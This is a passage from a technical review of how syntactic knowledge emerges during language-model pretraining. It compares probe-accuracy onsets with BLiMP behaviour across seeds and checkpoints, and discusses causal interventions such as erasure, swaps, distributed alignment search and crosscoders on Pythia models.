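| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | begin to use context |
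| after 2,000 | falls slowly in larger models | use context increasingly well |

The smallest models' predictions differed across seeds about as much at the end of training as at the start. Predictions of function words became similar across seeds sooner and more fully than those of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Predictions of rare tokens differed more across seeds at the end of training than at step 0. The probabilities the models assigned to BLiMP's sentence pairs went through broadly the same phases.

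Probe scores begin to rise around step 1,000, midway through the phase when predictions from different seeds diverge. At that point, all the models are starting to represent syntax in a form that a probe can decode, but context affects their predictions differently. Close agreement between probe curves is therefore poor evidence that the models have begun to use syntax in the same way or at the same time.

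### Five onsets and a smooth average

Suppose that in five runs, a score jumps from 50 to 90 between one checkpoint and the next, reaching 90 at steps 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000. The mean onset is step 5,000 and the standard deviation is 3,162 steps. With five runs, the 95% interval for the mean is

$$5{,}000 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{3{,}162}{\sqrt{5}} = 5{,}000 \pm 3{,}926$$

or about 1,100 to 8,900. This is an interval for the average onset over many runs. For the onset of one further run, the same method gives a range that extends below zero, which is impossible. Working with logarithms avoids this and gives a range from about step 650 to step 28,000. Five seeds can therefore leave the date of an onset very uncertain, even when every individual run has a clear one.

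The average of the five curves looks like this:

| Step | Runs that have jumped | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 58 | 18 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 66 | 22 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 74 | 22 |
| 6,000 | 4 | 82 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 90 | 0 |

The average across runs climbs over thousands of steps, although no single run took that long. It also starts to rise at step 2,000, when the earliest run does, which is sooner than a typical run. If the band showing the spread across runs is wide during the rise and narrow before and after it, that is a sign that the runs differ mainly in timing.

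One remedy is to shift each curve before averaging so that its onset falls at zero. But lining up noisy curves at their largest jumps will create a jump in the average even if there was no real jump. To avoid this, researchers can locate the onsets using half of the test sentences and average the scores from the other half.

### What a study should report

A study should state how many models the researchers pretrained, whether the seeds changed the initial weights, the data order or both, and which source of variation each error bar covers. It should show every run's curve and onset alongside the average. If a run failed, the study should report the results with and without it and give the rule for calling it a failure.

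Researchers who claim that one kind of syntax emerges before another should compare the two onsets within each run, since a run that is late on one may be late on both. If each run were equally likely to show either order, five runs would all agree about 6% of the time, and six runs about 3%.

Measuring small differences in final scores also takes several seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), BLiMP accuracy varied by 1.6 points across three seeds of an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. The estimated effect of training on artificial data first ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have shown either a gain or a loss.

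For a large model with only one run, such as OLMo-2-7B, researchers can still measure the variation from probes and test sentences, but they should describe the onset as specific to that run. The spread among runs of smaller models gives a rough idea of how much another run might differ, though the irregular timing in the 410-million-parameter Pythias suggests that this spread could underestimate the difference.

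## Comparing probe curves with grammatical behaviour

A lag between two onsets matters most when it separates what a probe can decode from what the model itself predicts. If a model's grammar improves thousands of steps after a probe can decode the relevant syntax, the model may not have been using that syntax in between. The comparison is difficult because a model can do well on some tests of grammar without using syntax.

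### Scoring a minimal pair

For an autoregressive model, the usual score for a sentence $S$ is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities:

$$\log P(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. In "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and the same sentence with "are", the words before the verb add the same amount to both scores, so the result depends only on the verb and the words after it.

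For a masked model, researchers hide each token in turn, as Chen and colleagues did, and add up the log probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid S_{\setminus i})$$

Here $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without token $i$, and PLL stands for pseudo-log-likelihood. The words before the verb now matter too, because when the model has to restore "key", the visible verb is a clue to whether the missing noun is singular. The score therefore depends on predicting the subject from the verb as well as the verb from the subject.

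Adding log probabilities puts words with more tokens at a disadvantage. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, note that Pythia's tokenizer splits "admires" in two but keeps "admire" whole. If the two pieces of "admires" have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9, and "admire" has a probability of 0.03, the sums are −6.8 and −5.1 bits, so "admire" scores higher. Averaging over tokens raises "admires" to −3.4 bits and reverses the result. In Michaelov and Arnett's tests, averaging favoured the two-token singular in every case after the earliest stage of training, so it isn't a safe correction. Liu and colleagues average the log probabilities, while Agarwal and colleagues add them.

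Word frequency alone can determine which sentence of a minimal pair a model prefers. Pythia's training text contains "is" 2.06 billion times and "are" 816 million times. A model that had learned only these frequencies would favour "The key to the cabinets is on the table" over the same sentence with "are" by $\log_2(2.06/0.816) = 1.3$ bits. It would be right despite the attractor, without having any information about the subject, but it would also wrongly prefer "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

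This happens on a real benchmark, BLiMP. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that uses only word frequencies. It got every pair right in seven of the benchmark's 67 sets and every pair wrong in eight.

### Where the two kinds of curve agree

Liu and colleagues ran BLiMP and their linguistic probes on the same RoBERTa checkpoints. Accuracy on irregular forms ("broke" or "broken"), determiner-noun agreement and subject-verb agreement reached 97% of its maximum no later than the probe scores did. Some other BLiMP tests took longer. Liu and colleagues see the match as support for their probe results, since BLiMP involves no trained classifier that could have learned the task itself.

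A percentage of the maximum favours the curve that starts higher, though, which is often BLiMP's. Suppose a BLiMP curve rose from 50 to 95 and a probe curve from 20 to 95, and both closed the same share of their remaining gap at every step. The probe curve would need nearly 20% more steps to reach 97% of its maximum. Most checkpoints are also 20,000 steps apart, which is too far to show which curve rose first.

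Zhang and colleagues found a similar match when they varied the amount of pretraining text. Probe accuracy, codelength and BLiMP accuracy all improved rapidly between 1 million and 10 million words and changed little after 100 million. At 100 million words, BLiMP accuracy was within 9 points of human accuracy. But even the RoBERTa trained on 30 billion words did not do well on BLiMP's quantifier tests, such as preferring "Nobody ate more than two cookies" to "Nobody ate at least two cookies".

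The order in which models learn BLiMP's tests seems to be fairly stable. Choshen and colleagues trained small GPT-2 and Transformer-XL models and recorded each checkpoint's accuracy on each of the 67 tests. After 10,000 steps, these accuracies correlated very highly between seeds. Two sizes of GPT-2 correlated above 0.9 when compared at points where they predicted text equally well, and they largely agreed on individual sentence pairs. The training text made more difference than the seed, but its effect shrank during training. In BLiMP results pooled from many papers, Graichen and colleagues found a related pattern among finished models, where a model that ranks high on one phenomenon tends to rank high on the others.

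The correlations show that models do well and badly on the same tests, but not that they learn them in the same order. Fifteen test sets on which word frequency alone gives a score of 0% or 100% could produce a high correlation early in training, before the models have learned any grammar. *Language acquisition* (2023) also reports a consistent order in GPT-2 models and suggests that it may partly reflect how common each construction is. Accuracy on some difficult sentences with nested clauses never rose above chance, so a fully trained model can still lack some of the abilities the benchmark tests.

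### What the average hides

A model could choose between "is" and "are" by picking the more frequent verb, agreeing with the noun just before the verb, or agreeing with the subject.

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | More frequent verb | Preceding noun | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key | is | right | right | right |
| The keys | are | wrong | right | right |
| The key to the cabinet | is | right | right | right |
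| The keys to the cabinets | are | wrong | right | right |
| The key to the cabinets | is | right | wrong | right |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | wrong | wrong | right |
| **Average** | | **50%** | **67%** | **100%** |

A model that moved from the first rule to the second would improve from 50% to 67% on average. It would also go from always right to always wrong on "The key to the cabinets", and it still wouldn't use the subject when another noun intervenes.

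Michaelov and Arnett found roughly this sequence in the PolyPythias. Average accuracy changed little until steps 256 to 512 and then rose, slowly in the smaller models. Accuracy in individual conditions changed earlier and more sharply. At first, the models nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are". Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects, except where a singular noun came before the verb, and fell on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. Accuracy improved in all conditions only after that. The pattern was reversed for the 15 other verbs they tested, whose plural forms are more frequent than their singular forms.

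They suggest that the models follow the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs of words, then of longer sequences. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this idea on ordinary text with 1,418 checkpoints. These came from Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights and from small models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. At each checkpoint, they fitted the model's log probability for a word $w$ in context $c$ by

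$$\log p(w \mid c) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_1(w) + \beta_2 \log p_5(w \mid c) + \beta_3\,\mathrm{sim}(w,c)$$

where $p_1$ is the word's overall frequency, $p_5$ is its probability after the preceding four words, estimated by counting, and sim measures how close its meaning is to the context. The weight on frequency rose first, then fell as the weight on $p_5$ rose, and then both changed more slowly.

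These three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities, depending on the model, when the influence of word frequency reached its early peak. The fit then dropped sharply, though not below 50%. Even a fit of 98% would not rule out a role for syntax, because most of the variance is between common and rare words. A model could go from ignoring a verb's subject to always making the verb agree with it without much effect on the total.

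BLiMP's overall score can also hide failures. *BLiMP* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, recommends looking at the separate phenomena for firmer conclusions. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report that a GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens averaged 74.8% on BLiMP and one trained on 10 billion averaged 80.1%. On one test of reflexive pronouns, however, the models scored 37.2% and 36.2% respectively, and accuracy rose and then fell again during training.

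Some accuracy curves fall because the model has stopped following a simple rule. One of BLiMP's reflexive tests can be solved by always choosing "he" or "she" over "himself" or "herself". Choshen and colleagues found that accuracy on such tests can start high and then decline. Accuracy on one test may therefore fall while the model learns other parts of grammar.

In other cases, the model has seen too few examples. When Renduchintala and Bhatia replaced 0.01% of the training text with passages that contained about 30 examples of the reflexive construction, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 72.3%. A probe for general syntax could not have predicted which construction needed more examples.

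### Probe scores and behaviour in 32 models

If probe scores reflect the syntax that models use, models with higher scores should also do better on BLiMP. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 32 fully trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. They trained three syntactic probes on newspaper text and applied the probe from the best layer to the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair.

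The first was the structural probe. The second replaces its linear map with a rotation and a separate scale for each direction. The third picks each word's syntactic head, so it also has to get the direction of the link right. The control was the non-syntactic probe for distances between GloVe word vectors. For each probe, they fitted a line across the models:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \epsilon$$

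where $y$ is a model's BLiMP accuracy and $x$ is its probe score.

| Probe | Slope, all of BLiMP | p-value | Slope, subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | −0.108 |
| rotation and scale | 0.127 | 0.157 | −0.119 |
| syntactic head | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.205 |
| control (structural probe's layers) | 0.127 | 0.165 | −0.343 |

None of these slopes is statistically significant. With a slope of 0.133, a model whose attachment score is ten points higher would be expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Of the 13 phenomena, only agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent was significantly related to a syntactic probe, and only to the first two. The control probe, which was designed to ignore syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms, so one significant result among 13 is weak evidence.

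Agarwal and colleagues' results are less decisive than their conclusion that probing doesn't predict grammatical performance at all. The p-value and the number of models imply a 95% interval for the first slope from about −0.04 to 0.30, which is consistent with no relationship but also with a gain of three points on BLiMP for every ten points of attachment score.

They also looked at individual sentences in four difficult BLiMP sets. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the relevant arc connects "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four sets, for most models, whether the structural probe found the relevant arc matched whether the model succeeded on the minimal pair in only about 40% to 60% of cases.

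The match rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the probe finds the arc in 50 of 100 sentences and the model gets 90 pairs right, including all 50 of those. The results match in those 50 cases and in the 10 where both fail, so the match rate is 60%. Yet the model is right every time the probe finds the arc and only 80% of the time when it doesn't. The match rate can't exceed $1-|a-b|$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of cases in which the probe and the model succeed, so 60% is the highest possible here. Comparing the model's accuracy when the probe finds the arc with its accuracy when the probe doesn't would be more informative.

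Another of their tests comes closer to this by checking, for each model and BLiMP set, whether attachment scores were higher on sentences from pairs that the model got right. Scores were significantly higher for at least five models in only eight of the 67 sets. The sentences in each set are generated from templates, so their trees may differ too little for this test to detect much.

### Finished models and a single run

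These results don't show whether the two scores change together during training. Finished models mostly do well on BLiMP, and Agarwal and colleagues themselves mention how little their overall accuracy varies. A narrow range weakens a correlation. If two measures have a correlation of $r$ over a wide range, and the spread of one of them shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its original size, the correlation becomes

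$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

provided the relationship is linear with even scatter. A correlation of 0.9 over a whole training run would drop to 0.38 among models with a fifth of the spread. The 32 models also differ in design, training text and tokenizer, all of which can affect either score. Within one run, these stay the same.

On the difficult sets, however, the models' accuracy varied widely. A narrow range therefore can't explain why the critical arc predicted success so poorly.

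The labels may explain some of it. An automatic parser, Stanza, produced the trees, so a probe loses points when it is right and Stanza is wrong. These mistakes hardly affect comparisons between models if they lower every model's score by about the same amount, but they affect comparisons between sentences more. Another problem is that the annotation scheme, Universal Dependencies, often has no arc between a subject and the verb that agrees with it, as with "keys" and "are". Agarwal and colleagues dropped such cases, which left 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement sets.

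A probe trained to predict grammaticality itself is closer to what BLiMP tests. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained one to separate ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe was more accurate on BLiMP than the model's sentence probabilities, and the two scores correlated only weakly, at 0.23 to 0.31.

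In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested a simpler probe on 25 models, using the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On BLiMP pairs, the probe was up to 13 points less accurate than sentence probability in small models and up to 7 points more accurate in large ones. Which measure did better also depended on the grammatical construction. Both studies used finished models, so it is unknown which measure improves first during training.

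### Comparing the curves at the same checkpoints

A useful comparison of probe curves with grammatical behaviour uses the same phenomenon, sentences and checkpoints for both. The choice of sentences can change a probe's onset. In Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes of the same OLMo-2 1B run, onset was at step 1,000 when one loaded word revealed the answer, and at step 5,000 when the answer depended on how words combined. The later onset ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four seeds.

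For agreement in Pythia, a researcher could use sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", with each noun either singular or plural. At each checkpoint, a probe would predict the subject's number from the hidden state at the last word. The researcher should train the probe on other nouns, with the same four combinations equally common. A probe that detected only the second noun's number would then score 50%. With a masked language model, the researcher must mask the verb and probe that position, or the probe could detect the number from the verb.

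The behavioural score should measure the effect of the subject alone. Let $r_t(c)$ be the log of the probability of "are" divided by the probability of "is" after beginning $c$, at checkpoint $t$. Then calculate

$$E_t = r_t(\text{The keys to the cabinet}) - r_t(\text{The key to the cabinet})$$

and average it over many nouns, including plural attractors. Word frequency adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out, and so does the noun before the verb. A model that followed either of those rules would have an $E_t$ of zero.

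The onset of both curves can then be defined as the first checkpoint where the score is two standard deviations above its step-0 value. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports that BLiMP accuracy can vary by a few points between checkpoints of the same run, so the score should also stay above that threshold for the next two checkpoints. This rule is biased towards an earlier onset for the less noisy measure, so the researcher should also find the point where each curve has made half of its total improvement. The order of the two curves is doubtful if it holds under only one of these rules.

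Suppose five runs give these onsets:

| Run | Probe onset | Behavioural onset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 2.3 |

On average (geometric mean), behaviour takes 2.3 times as many steps as the probe, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 2.9.

The interval does not account for the gaps between checkpoints. With Pythia's spacing, the probe's onset in run 1 could fall between steps 512 and 1,000, and the behavioural onset between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 5.9. For a model with only one run, the researcher can at least estimate the uncertainty from the choice of nouns by resampling the nouns and recalculating both onsets each time.

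### What each order can mean

If the probe improves before behaviour does, the model may contain the subject's number for a while before using it. It may still lack the attention heads that carry the number to the verb, which would fit the finding that syntactic attention structure preceded gains on BLiMP in BERT. But accuracy can lag even when the subject already affects the model's predictions. Suppose frequency favours "is" by 1.3 bits and a plural subject shifts the balance towards "are" by 1 bit. The model still gives "is" the higher probability and gets every plural subject wrong. $E_t$ would detect the subject's effect, so a lag that remains when behaviour is measured by $E_t$ is better evidence of delayed use. Confirming delayed use requires intervening on the hidden states.

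If behaviour improves before probe scores do, the most likely explanation is that the model is using a shortcut. In the PolyPythias, average agreement accuracy usually begins to rise between steps 256 and 512, while van der Wal and colleagues' probe scores begin to rise at around step 1,000. The early rise in accuracy probably comes from matching the verb to the noun before it. Even $E_t$ can be affected by a shortcut if the model has learned that "keys" and "are" tend to occur in the same passage. This is plausible because Choshen and colleagues found that early checkpoints resembled models that ignore word order. A researcher can check whether "keys" raises the probability of "are" as much in "The cabinet with the keys" as it does when "keys" is the subject. If it does, the model isn't distinguishing the subject from other nouns. If the effect is specific to the subject, the probe may be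 too weak or on the wrong layer.

If the two onsets coincide, the model may start using grammatical number as soon as its hidden states contain it, or the checkpoints may be too far apart to show a lag. A general improvement in the hidden states could also raise both curves. If the GloVe control probe's score rises at the same time, the coincidence is weak evidence of a link between the decoded syntax and the model's grammar.

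## Testing when decodable syntax starts to be used

Suppose a model's hidden state contains a number $z$ that is +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and that this is already true at the first checkpoint and never changes. The model multiplies $z$ by an output weight $w$ to choose between "are" and "is":

$$\log\frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})} = wz$$

During training, only $w$ grows:

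| Checkpoint | Output weight $w$ | Probe accuracy | Probability of the right verb | Shift in log odds after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| middle | 0.5 | 100% | 0.62 | 1 |
| late | 3 | 100% | 0.95 | 6 |

Retraining the probe at each checkpoint makes no difference, because the probe receives $z$, and $w$ comes later in the network. The probe's curve would look the same if the model never learned to use $z$. Detecting the change requires an intervention, such as replacing the $z$ of a singular sentence with that of a plural one. This moves the log odds from $-w$ to $w$, a shift of $2w$.

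In this model, the swap has the same effect as changing "key" to "keys" in the prompt, because $z$ is the only route from the subject to the verb. A real model may have several routes, and researchers don't know in advance where it stores the subject's number. Methods for testing whether a model uses this information differ mainly in how they locate it. These methods test a checkpoint as it is. Chen and colleagues instead penalized an attention pattern during training, which tests what the model needs in order to learn.

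### Erasing and swapping

The simplest test is to remove the information. If $a$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the hidden state without it is

$$h' = h - (a^\top h)\,a$$

Researchers usually train another probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than guessing. In the worked model, erasure sets $z$ to 0, so the probability of the right verb is 0.50 at every checkpoint. This is unchanged at the early checkpoint, a drop of 0.12 at the middle one and a drop of 0.45 at the late one.

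*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this approach and applied it to properties such as parts of speech in BERT, measuring how erasure changed the model's word predictions. It found that a high probe score did not necessarily mean the model used the property. Erased directions can also carry unrelated information, so a fair control erases the same number of random directions.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) looked for the encoding of grammatical number that BERT uses for agreement, a task that requires this information. It found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs, so a direction learned from one may fail on the other.

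Erasure can also give the later layers something they never normally receive. In the worked model, $z$ is always +1 or −1, never 0. A swap avoids this along the chosen direction by taking the new value from another sentence. If $h_b$ is the hidden state of the sentence under test (the base) and $h_s$ is that of the other sentence (the source), the edited state is

$$\tilde h = h_b + a\,a^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

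The direction $a$ can come from a probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it instead. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed, performs the swap on many pairs of sentences and adjusts $a$ to minimize

$$-\sum \log \tilde p(y_s \mid b, s)$$

where $y_s$ is the word that fits the source sentence and $\tilde p$ is the model's prediction after the swap. The search thus favours the direction with the greatest influence on the output, while a probe favours the one that best predicts the label.

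*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and tested it on networks that judged whether things were equal or whether one word entailed another. The search found a perfect match for both relations, but the representation of entailment broke down into parts that identified the individual words. A direction that seems to encode "plural" could similarly encode the identity of particular nouns, so researchers should test it on nouns that were not used in the search.

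### Syntactic tasks in Pythia

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared ways of choosing the direction on 29 tasks, 28 of them adapted from an existing set of grammatical tests. In one task, the base sentence begins "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source begins "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They measured each swap by

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b\mid b)}{p(y_s\mid b)}\cdot\frac{\tilde p(y_s\mid b,s)}{\tilde p(y_b\mid b,s)}\right)$$

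where $y_b$ is the word that fits the base sentence. This is the shift in log odds from the worked model, where it was 0, 1 and 6. They tried the swap at several positions in the sentence, took the most effective position in each layer and averaged over the layers. These are the results for the finished Pythia-1B, averaged over all tasks:

| How they chose the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
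| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| difference between the two classes' averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| at random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

An effect of 3.66 multiplies the odds by about 39, so the probe's directions clearly influence the model's choice of word. The directions learned by DAS multiply the odds by more than 40,000, but much of that effect comes from the search itself. Arora and colleagues showed this by rerunning everything with "dog" and "give" in place of the two expected words. Selectivity here is the effect on the real words minus the effect on these arbitrary ones, so it can exceed the effect itself when the control effect is negative. DAS is less selective than the probe.

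They then followed two tasks through Pythia-1B's training. The first concerned negative polarity items, words such as "any" that need a negative context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if the sentence begins with "The", it needs "some". At step 1,000, the swap worked at the first word in all but the last layer, and at the main verb, "landed". By step 2,000, it also worked at "has" in the middle layers, but at the first word it now worked only in the early layers. By step 3,000, it also worked at "that".

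The second task concerned filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "who" appears away from the position where we interpret it. "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" is complete, but if "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs another word at the end, such as "him". At step 2,000, the swap worked at "who" or "that", at the following "the" and at the last word. It worked at the main verb only after step 10,000.

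Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns both mechanisms in discrete stages. At first it moves the information directly from the word that differs to the position where it makes the prediction, and later it adds intermediate positions to that path. The order of the stages is informative, but checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart are weak evidence that each stage began suddenly.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found a smoother rise for filler-gap dependencies. They applied DAS to 19 checkpoints of a model with the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2, trained on 100 million tokens of text meant to resemble what a child encounters. On questions such as "What did the student read?", the effect rose from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens to about 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million.

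The two findings are compatible. Desai and Nair report the largest effect at any layer and position, which shows how strong the mechanism is but not which positions belong to it. A new position could become part of the mechanism without changing the maximum. Their rule that values above 8 indicate a strong mechanism is doubtful, because they based it on the Pythia results, which are averages over layers, and a maximum over layers will be higher than an average.

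They also tried directions learned from one construction on another. Directions from questions shifted the predictions for sentences like "The book, the author read" by 6.2, and directions from those sentences shifted those for questions by 7.8. A direction that only steered the output towards one arbitrary word would be less likely to transfer, so these results partly answer the worry about DAS. But in both constructions the sign of a gap is a punctuation mark, and Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation may have influenced the results.

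### Following one feature through training

A new search at each checkpoint finds a new direction, and it isn't obvious that two such directions represent the same thing. A crosscoder deals with this by describing the hidden states of several checkpoints with one shared dictionary:

$$h^{(t)} \approx \sum_f z_f\,D_f^{(t)}$$

Let $z_f$ be the activation of feature $f$ on a token, and let $D_f^{(t)}$ be the feature's direction at checkpoint $t$. Training the dictionary keeps most features inactive on any one token. A feature for plural subjects can then keep the same index in the dictionary even if its direction changes between checkpoints.

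Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding through time*, use crosscoders to match features across checkpoints. They measure when each feature becomes causally important for a task by comparing its effect at one checkpoint with its effect at others. In the worked model, removing $z$ lowers the log odds of the right verb by 0, 0.5 and 3 at the three checkpoints, which is 0%, 14% and 86% of the total. The feature is equally strong in the hidden states at all three, so measuring its strength would add nothing to the probe's result. But effects of 0, 0.005 and 0.03 would give the same percentages, so a study should also report the absolute effects.

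In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of dictionary and found that most features begin to form around one point in training, while more complex patterns form later. They used attribution to estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's performance.

The date at which a feature becomes important also depends on the dictionary. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features. A single feature for plural subjects in one dictionary might correspond to several narrower features in another, each with its own date of becoming important.

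### Decodable at step 1,000, with no clear effect

Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. A probe could already decode the relevant variable almost perfectly at step 1,000 in every model. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state and compared the change in the model's answer score with the changes produced by random directions of the same length.

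In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. Four of the other five effects were negative, all in the first 2,000 steps. The one positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would put about two of 48 results outside that range, so the positive effect may be due to chance. The four negative effects are harder to attribute to chance because they occur so close together.

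None of these tasks was syntactic. They tested contrasts between answer formats, distracting cues, prior expectations and interference from related but wrong patterns. The study also differs from that of Arora and colleagues in most other respects:

| | Arora and colleagues | Xun |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | swap a value with another sentence | add a step of chosen length |
| Direction | probe, DAS and others | probe |
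| Place | best position in each layer, averaged over layers | one site for each model, checkpoint and task |
| Score | log odds between two words | right answer's score minus that of its strongest rival |
| Comparison | random directions, arbitrary words | random directions |

The choice of direction can't be the whole explanation, because the probe's directions clearly affected grammar in Pythia-1B, while Xun found no clear effect in the same model at the end of training. Running both kinds of edit on the same agreement sentences would show how much of this difference comes from the edit and how much from the task.

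Xun offers a different explanation, that the models represent the variable more and more strongly in their hidden states while their later layers use it less and less. The typical size of the hidden states along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold during training, but the effect of a push stayed tiny. This doesn't show that the later layers use the variable less. Suppose $z$ in the worked model grew from ±1 to ±10 while $w$ shrank from 3 to 0.3. The predictions would be the same, and a swap would still shift the log odds by 6. But a push of length 1 would shift them by 0.3 instead of 3, and dividing that by the size of $z$, as Xun does, would make the effect seem a hundred times smaller.

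In Xun's largest model, the typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end. A push of length 1 was therefore 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. Xun also tried other lengths and found no response, which counts against the idea that the push was too weak. But the study can't rule out small effects in the two largest models, where a typical random push had a larger effect than any push along the probe's direction in the whole study.

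Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used much larger pushes, half the length of the hidden state, and did find effects in Pythia. Their prompts assign a task to each of six entities, add distracting text and then ask for one of the tasks. When the model gave the wrong answer, they pushed the hidden state away from that answer and towards another. These are the errors they corrected in Pythia-1.4B:

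| Step | Errors | Push towards the right answer | Push towards the probe's answer | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |

At step 1,000, even a push towards the right answer had almost no effect. By step 8,000, the later layers responded to it nearly as well as they ever would. If the experiment had only pushed towards the probe's answer, much of this change would have appeared to happen after step 8,000. That later gain probably came from the probe being correct more often, although the totals that Ravulapalli and Chadha saved aren't enough to confirm this. In Pythia-6.9B, the response to the right answer developed more slowly, from 13% to 46% and then 87%.

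### How the output weights lag behind

In the worked model, the late change is in the output weights. He and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in Pythia. In its last step, Pythia gives each word $v$ the score $h\cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_v$ is that word's list of weights. The choice between "are" and "is" therefore depends on $h\cdot(w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}})$. A researcher can combine $h$ from one checkpoint with the weights from another.

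At step 1,000, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher score than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but applying the finished model's output weights to the same hidden state gives "are" the higher score. On a set of such sentences, using the finished model's weights raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. This result is fragile, because accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues rotated the final weights to match the early ones as closely as possible before applying them.

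The gap between probe and prediction was clearer in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a probe could decode the subject's number almost perfectly, even for nouns the probe had not been trained on. The model's choice of verb was still at chance, and using output weights from other intermediate checkpoints did not improve it. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) found the same order in small transformers trained on tasks such as arithmetic and sorting, where a probe could extract the right answer before the model could produce it.

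The subject can affect the output even when accuracy is at chance, because the greater frequency of "is" can outweigh that effect. Ravulapalli and Chadha make a similar point with a model that always gives the same answer, even though its score for the other answer shows which one is right. The model may therefore start to use number before the end of the delay that He and colleagues measured. Comparing the log odds after singular and plural subjects at step 512 would help to settle this.

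He and colleagues also trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in the learning rate of the output weights, which was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate or four times the normal rate. The model's own predictions caught up with a probe by step 2,048 at the slowest rate and by step 1,024 at the other two. The early gap between the predictions and the probe was smaller when the output weights learned faster. The final losses were nearly the same.

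That test used the frequency of the next token rather than grammar, and each setting had only one run. Still, it is direct evidence that the delay between when a feature can be decoded and when the model uses it depends partly on a training setting. Two models could encode syntax at the same step but start to express it at different steps just because their output weights learn at different speeds.

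### When an edit has no effect

A model may use information and still not respond to an edit if it has a second copy of that information. If two coordinates both carry the subject's number with an output weight of 1.5 each, swapping one shifts the log odds by 3 instead of 6. If a later layer can restore the missing value from the other copy, the shift may be zero.

The second copy can also be at a different word. Once the model has carried the number of "keys" forward to "cabinet", an edit at "keys" comes too late. This can distort a curve of the edit's effect over training. In the task with "any", editing at the first word was effective in nearly all layers at step 1,000 but only in the early layers at step 2,000. Someone who tested only a late layer at that word would conclude that the model had started to use negation and then stopped. The shift from working out a word's category in context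 to storing it with the word could mislead a researcher in the same way.

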